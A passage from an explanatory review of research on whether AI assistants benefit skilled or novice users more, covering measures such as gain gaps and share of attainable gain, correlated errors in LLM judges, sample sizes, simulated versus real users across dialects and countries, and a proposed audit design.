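Skilled people also gained more in some studies that measured work rather than learning. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment by Otis and colleagues, who gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average profits didn't clearly change, but businesses that had been doing well improved and those that had been doing badly got worse. Cruces and colleagues also cite data from more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers got most of the productivity gains.

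The type of task could explain this. The email task in Argentina gave both the user and the AI all the information needed to solve it. An entrepreneur has to describe a business the AI has never seen and then decide which suggestions suit it. Two entrepreneurs using the same adviser might get very different values of a in the formula, and one might even follow advice worse than her own plan.

*AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern. Novices usually gained more on simple tasks, possibly by submitting the AI's work unchanged, but results on complex tasks were mixed. The review classes a task as complex if it rates high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments used simple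 tasks, so the literature may exaggerate how often AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled users.

Riedl and Weidmann provide a more controlled test, because they know how often each AI could answer each question alone. They found that people gained from conversation even on questions the AI usually got wrong. In a second dataset, where people saw fixed AI advice and couldn't reply to it, they did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question an AI may therefore matter most when its first answer is poor. But all the questions were multiple choice, which require much less direction than running a business.

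### Time limits

Short deadlines may help novices catch up. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), data-science students with more technical experience did better when they used language models, but the gap was smaller in tasks done under time pressure during lectures than in two-week assignments. An expert with two weeks can find the AI's mistakes and improve on its plan, but she can't add much when time is short.

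Ma and colleagues' results fit this account. The original hiring test allowed several days, and the experts who began by exploring the data ran out of time. With more time, they might have produced the most complete and most valid notebooks. But neither study varied the time limit while keeping the task the same. The students' assignments also differed from their lecture tasks in ways other than time, so the data can't separate the effect of time from that of the task.

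### Task skill, AI fluency and self-selection

Only Riedl and Weidmann clearly separate task skill from AI fluency, because they estimated both abilities in the same people. Their results suggest that AI reduces the advantage of task skill and rewards AI fluency. Anthropic's ratings of expertise in Claude Code mix the two, since a user who gives precise directions may understand the subject well, be good at instructing an AI, or both.

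Time spent with AI may not be a good measure of fluency. People who had used Anthropic's AI for longer had more success, but *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* found that students' technical experience predicted their results, while their experience with language models did not. Practice with AI may help with everyday requests but do little for someone who can't tell whether a statistical analysis makes sense.

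In the Argentine experiment, the more educated participants were somewhat more fluent in using the assistant. They gave it more detailed instructions and were 7 percentage points more likely to begin with a very specific request. But both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about the same share of the task. These differences in use seem small compared with the difference in how well the groups worked alone, and in that case the formula predicts a narrower gap.

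Experiments can assign access to the AI at random, but people still choose whether and how to use it. In Argentina, 81% of the less educated participants with access to the assistant used it, compared with 86% of the more educated ones. The difference may be larger outside experiments, since Cruces and colleagues cite evidence that AI use is already more common among educated workers. A tool that narrows the gap between its skilled and unskilled users can still widen the gap in the whole population if skilled people are much more likely to use it.

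The claim that AI helps novices most is well supported for short, self-contained work that the AI can largely do itself, but much less certain for open-ended work, where the user has to decide what the assistant should try to do. No study here measured users' task skill and AI fluency beforehand, then randomly varied both access to AI and how much direction the task needed.

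## How to measure unequal help

Suppose researchers give experts and beginners the same tasks, scored out of 100. Some people in each group work alone, some use the assistant, and some get the best help anyone could feasibly give.

| Group | Alone | With the assistant | With the best feasible help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Beginners | 30 | 55 | 80 |

Whether the assistant serves beginners worse depends on what the researchers do with these six numbers.

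### The main measures

The level gap is the difference between groups in how well they do with the assistant. Here it is 30 points, down from 40 when everyone worked alone. It matters most when the groups compete for something, such as a job. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. An assistant that brought experts only to 75 and left beginners at 55 would narrow the gap to 20 without making anyone better off.

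The gain gap is the difference between groups in how much the assistant improves their results. Beginners gain 25 points and experts gain 15, so the gap is 10 points in the beginners' favour. A school deciding which students get a limited number of licences would want to know this. The gain gap does not account for how much more each group could have gained.

The share of attainable gain does:

(score with the assistant − score alone) / (score with the best feasible help − score alone).

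Experts get 15 of a possible 20 points, or 75%, while beginners get 25 of a possible 50, or 50%. These percentages are the best measure of whether the assistant adapts better to some users than others, because they compare the points each group got with what good help would have given that group.

Worst-group performance is the score of the group that does worst with the assistant, here 55. It suits tasks where a low score is dangerous, such as driving a wheelchair. Lowering experts' scores can't improve it. With many small groups, though, one group will score lowest by chance even if the assistant serves them all equally well.

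These all measure outcomes. The tutoring studies showed that outcomes can differ widely between groups even when an assistant predicts both groups' behaviour equally well.

### When a percentage misleads

Education researchers use a measure much like the share of attainable gain, called normalized gain, which divides a class's improvement by the distance between its starting score and 100%. In the example it is 50% for experts and 36% for beginners. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined test scores from 4,551 students in 89 university science and mathematics courses. They found that normalized gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores. For example, a 10-point improvement is a normalized gain of 33% for a group that starts at 70, but 14% for one that starts at 30. They also cite a study in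 which men seemed to learn more than women, but only by this measure.

The alternative they tested, Cohen's d, divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points in both groups, experts improve by 0.75 standard deviations and beginners by 1.25, so beginners again improve more.

The share of attainable gain can mislead in the same way, especially for the group with the least room to improve. If the best help could actually raise experts' scores to 100 instead of 90, their share would fall from 75% to 50% and the disparity would disappear. Researchers should therefore publish the raw scores next to the percentages.

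### Estimating the best feasible help

Nobody can observe the best feasible help directly, but researchers can use several stand-ins. One is a skilled human helper, like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study. Another is the same assistant when it is given the user's goal and measured skill, which removes inference errors but keeps the assistant's other limits. A third is a stronger and more expensive model.

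The AI's score when it works alone is easy to obtain and can stand in for how well a user could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices did much better with language models than without them, but often worse than the models did by themselves, so those novices could have got more from the same models. The solo score makes little sense as a stand-in when the user is supposed to learn something. It also isn't an upper limit, since Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved with AI even on questions the AI couldn't solve.

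With any of these stand-ins, the true best score may be higher than the stand-in's, so the calculated share is more likely to be too high than too low. Researchers could try several kinds of help and use the best one for each group. But the highest of several noisy averages is partly luck, so they should choose the best kind with half of the participants and measure its score with the other half.

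### Time and effort until useful help arrives

Two users may get the same result after very different amounts of work. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) measures effort by counting the user's replies after the opening request and their total length. It leaves out conversations that end after the assistant's first answer, because these need no further input. With real users, that rule would also leave out everyone who gave up after one bad answer. Length is also only a rough guide to effort, because a ten-word reply takes far more effort for someone who types with a single switch.

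Average times can also mislead, because they leave out users who never succeed. Suppose half the beginners get useful help after 10 minutes and the rest never do, while every expert gets it after 15. Beginners then look faster than experts. The restricted mean time corrects this by counting anyone who hasn't succeeded by a chosen cut-off as having taken that long. With a cut-off of 60 minutes, beginners average 35 and experts 15. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, includes an analysis of this kind.

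Evaluations should also report time alongside success. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to fix a robot's problems using requests for help written by language models. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. On one task, novices took a median of 81 seconds with these requests, compared with 152 seconds with requests written by people. The medians include failed trials, so novices who gave up quickly would also have lowered them. Here, novices also succeeded more often with the models' requests (about 61% against 52%), which makes it more likely that those requests really saved time, though the two sets of figures come from separate studies.

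In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, users who challenged the model's reasoning after a bad answer reached a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, and those who corrected a factual error did so 76.8% of the time. Rewording the request worked less often. Users have to know something is wrong before they can correct it, so people with little task skill may need more attempts. But asking for a simpler answer worked 80.3% of the time, and beginners can do that if they think of it.

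### Missing users and unequal tasks

Users who leave before the test can distort all of these measures. Suppose half the beginners in the example score 35 with the assistant and half score 75, which gives the average of 55. If half of the low scorers leave before the test, the average among the rest is 62, and the beginners' share of attainable gain seems to be 63% instead of 50%. A researcher who knew nothing about the missing quarter of beginners, except that each would have scored between 0 and 100, could say only that the true average for all beginners was between 46 and 71.

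Comparing everyday records also mixes the quality of the help with the difficulty of the requests. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, faced this problem with the search engine Bing. Older users seemed much better served than younger ones because they clicked more results, stayed on them longer and reworded fewer searches. But 30% of older users' searches were for a particular website, which is an easy kind of search to answer, compared with 13% of younger users'.

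The researchers then compared only searches with the same words, results page and final choice, and most of the difference between age groups disappeared. After all their checks, they found no difference in satisfaction between men and women, and older users seemed slightly more satisfied than younger ones.

Matching left only 1.2 million of the 32 million searches. To be sure that people wanted the same thing, the researchers kept only searches that ended with at least 30 seconds on the most popular result, which also removed most of the failed searches. They had also dropped every user whose reported age or sex differed from what their searches predicted. This removed the people who are least typical of their group, whom an assistant that estimates user types is most likely to misjudge. For a test of assistants, it is safer to match the tasks before anyone starts than to select among finished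 conversations.

### Satisfied users and agreeable judges

User ratings miss failures that users don't notice, and they can also hide differences in how hard people had to work. In the ExPerT study, Park and colleagues found that novices reported more mental demand than experts, yet ratings of the model's helpfulness and relevance varied only between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7 across levels of expertise.

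Automatic checks aren't enough to establish whether a user was helped, either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an AI service agent. Customers reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check counted as failures, and disagreed at least partly with the check in 33% of those it counted as successes. Some customers may have missed a mistake in their order, while others may have found an acceptable solution that the check didn't allow for.

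Many researchers instead use a language model as the judge, but the judge can miss errors that the assistant also misses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text from a GPT model because neither detects certain mistakes.

A judge that misses more of the wrong answers given to beginners can hide a disparity. Suppose the assistant gives right answers to 90% of experts and 70% of beginners. The judge accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers given to experts and 80% of those given to beginners. The measured success rates are then 92% for experts and 94% for beginners.

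Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small models, each prompted in two different ways, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were worth only 1.4. Hossain and colleagues advise checking judges against a small set of trusted labels. To measure a disparity, researchers need enough such labels for each group, because a judge's overall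 accuracy says nothing about where its errors fall.

### How many people a test needs

It takes far more people to show that two groups benefit differently than to show that they benefit on average. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) works through a case with gains of 15 and 25, the same as in the example here. If N people split equally between the two groups, and half of each group get the assistant, then

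standard error of the average gain = 2σ / √N,
standard error of the gain gap = 4σ / √N,

where σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error.

Suppose σ is 20 points. Detecting an average gain of 20 points requires N to be at least (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 20)², or 32 people. Detecting a gain gap of 10 points requires at least (2.8 × 4 × 20 / 10)², or 502 people. The gap requires about 16 times as many people because it is half as large as the average gain and its standard error is twice as large for the same N.

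A study with 32 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 10-point gain gap. If it did detect the gap, its estimate would average about 34 points. With 120 people, the 95% margin of error would still be plus or minus 14 points.

Unequal groups increase the number of participants needed. If only 10% were beginners, as in many user populations, the study would need about 1,400 people, so it is better to recruit equal numbers. Testing each person both with and without the assistant greatly reduces the number needed. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 126 people are enough. But people who use the assistant first may learn from it and then score higher without it.

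These figures depend on the size of the gap, which nobody knows beforehand. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* notes that such differences are often modest, so large enough studies are hard to run.

### Real and simulated customers in four countries

Developers often have a language model play the user to avoid the cost of recruiting people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Lost in Simulation*, using a set of customer-service tasks called τ-bench. In a retail task, a customer might want to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the AI agent has to find the order, follow the shop's rules and make the change. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer has received all the information the task requires.

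The researchers first kept the agent the same (GPT-4o) and changed only the simulated customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report a 9-point improvement without changing the agent.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four tasks from a set of 18 chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. The researchers set each task's level by how many times out of five GPT-4o had completed it when GPT-4o also simulated the customer. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups of about 40 people each. Participants in the other countries were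 all aged 18 to 34.

The calibration error in the table is the average distance, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people at each level of difficulty.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
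| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The differences between countries were not significant.

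The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with SAE speakers. The study doesn't establish why. Participants reported the English they use every day but may have typed differently to a shop's assistant, and the two groups used about the same number of words and polite phrases per message. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the 11-point gap is a difference in how well the groups did with the agent (a level gap), not in how much it helped them (a gain gap).

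Some of the calibration error is noise. If the agent really completes a task 20% of the time, it has a one-in-three chance of failing all five trial runs, and the task then counts as impossible. That may partly explain why Americans succeeded in 30.8% of the "0%" tasks. In a group of 40 people, even a perfect simulator would show an error of 4 or 5 points by chance. But the difference between the two dialect groups is larger. Simulated customers succeeded in 50% of the 18 tasks overall, so the error for a group that succeeded in 39.4% had to be at least 10.6 points.

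### Why simulated users can hide a disparity

A single simulated customer gives one success rate, which can't match two groups whose rates differ by 11 points. In this case it matched the SAE speakers almost exactly on average, so a developer who relied on it would have had no sign that anyone did worse.

Asking the simulator to play different kinds of people doesn't reliably reduce its calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian name and city, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the same method with Kenyan names raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for SAE speakers by 2.4.

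Simulated users also tend to be easy to help. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might write only that she needs help with a return, while a simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date. An assistant that can't handle vague requests would do well in such a test but fail the people who have the most trouble explaining what they want.

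The two studies also suggest that using simulators instead of people changes how often the user is blamed for a failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and held the customer responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A goal-inferring assistant's job includes inferring what a person wants from an incomplete request, so an audit should look for some of these "user errors".

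In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users in conversations about coding and writing. They sorted users' behaviour into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with 0 meaning identical. On coding, two samples of real users differed by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Combining simulators with different habits brought their overall behaviour closer to that of real users. But each simulator started with a written summary of the user's goal, so none was in the position of a beginner who can't yet say what he needs.

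Agreement between simulators isn't enough to show that a measured disparity is real. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared the simulated differences between countries with the real ones. About half of the comparisons were too uncertain to judge. Of the rest, 63.7% were wrong by more than 10 percentage points. Dropping the fifth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most lowered this only to 54.8%, because the models shared many of their errors. Shared errors cancel out when they affect both countries equally, but some affect one country more than the other. These were opinion surveys, and errors in simulating how people use an assistant may follow a different pattern.

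### A better average with fewer good answers

An average score can hide which users get the bad answers, even when the score for each answer is trustworthy. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) compared ways of deciding when an AI tutor should use an expensive model (GPT-5) and when a cheap one (Qwen3-8B) would do. GPT-5 scored the answers to 50 invented student questions on a scale of 1 to 5, for qualities such as correctness and helping the student to reason.

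| System | Average score | Answers within 0.5 of the expensive model's | Cost, relative to the expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 4.400 | 78% | 0.8% |
| Hard questions to the expensive model | 4.543 | 72% | 39.7% |
| Expensive model if the first answer scores badly | 4.695 | 88% | 32.0% |
| FairTutor | 4.760 | 92% | 28.4% |
| Expensive model only | 4.874 | 100% | 100% |

FairTutor has the cheap model plan and write an answer, then checks the answer and either accepts it, revises it or passes the question to the expensive model. Sending only the hard questions to the expensive model raised the average but left fewer answers close to the best. Nine questions that the cheap model had answered well enough no longer got a good enough answer, and eight of them were easy or of medium difficulty.

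Xu takes this to show that sorting by difficulty leaves easier questions unprotected. But those eight questions went to the cheap model under both systems, so the sorting can't have made their answers worse. More likely, the model wrote different answers the second time. The net change was three questions out of 50, which could easily be chance.

Xu's study compares cheap and expensive services and doesn't include groups of students. Still, if beginners mostly ask questions that look easy, this kind of system will spend its money on experts, and the average will rise while beginners get the same answers as before.

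The measured gap also depends on the judge and the reference. GPT-5 scored the cheap model's answers 0.474 points below its own on average, while a second judge, DeepSeek-V4, scored them only 0.277 points below GPT-5's. With a stricter threshold for accepting the cheap model's answers, FairTutor scored 4.890, slightly above the expensive model, so the expensive model alone was not quite the best feasible help.

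### A design for an audit

An audit of a goal-inferring assistant could combine these precautions as follows.

1. **Measure skill first.** Every participant takes a short test of task skill and another of AI fluency, both without the assistant. The researchers form the groups from these results and use fresh questions for everything afterwards. If they reused the first test as the unaided score, people who had merely been unlucky on it would count as beginners and then seem to improve.
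2. **Match the tasks.** Both groups get the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. The researchers present each goal as a situation or a picture of the finished result, so that participants have to find their own words and can't paste in the instructions. A separate sample of requests that people bring from their own work shows whether the assistant is weak on tasks that mainly one group has.
3. **Assign people at random to four arms.** One arm works with whatever tools people normally use, but without the assistant. The second has the ordinary assistant. The third has the assistant with its estimate of the user type switched off, and the fourth has the best available stand-in for ideal help, such as an expert human.
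4. **Grade blind.** Graders see only the finished work, in a uniform format, and don't know who produced it or in which arm. If an AI judge does most of the grading, people grade a random sample from each group to check it. Participants also answer questions about their own work, because a beginner may hand in something good that he doesn't understand.
5. **Follow up everyone who leaves.** The researchers count each person in the arm to which they assigned her, even if she stopped after one message. They pay leavers to take the final test and ask why they stopped. For those they can't reach, they report how the results would change under the best and worst assumptions.

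With two groups and four arms, the earlier calculation gives about 126 people in each of the eight combinations, or 1,008 in all. That is enough to detect a 10-point difference in gains between any two arms, but not enough to compare several measures and report whichever looks best, so the researchers should choose the main measure before they see the data.

The third arm shows whether adapting to the user causes the disparity. Suppose experts score 85 and beginners 55 with the estimate on, but 80 and 60 with it off. Then the estimate helps experts and hurts beginners. If both scores stay the same, something else causes the disparity, perhaps goals that are hard to infer.

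Researchers can easily switch off an explicit estimate of a user's skill by giving everyone the same level and clearing the stored history. They can't do this with an implicit estimate. The closest substitute is to have someone rewrite each request in neutral language, with the same facts, and compare the assistant's answers to the two versions. Rewriting removes clues that the assistant could have used well along with those it used badly.

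Researchers cannot recruit groups of 126 for some kinds of users, such as people who steer a robotic arm with a sip-and-puff switch. They can instead test each person many times, alternating at random between versions of the assistant, and report each person's results separately. Two people with the same diagnosis may need opposite kinds of help, so an average of their results would not describe either of them.
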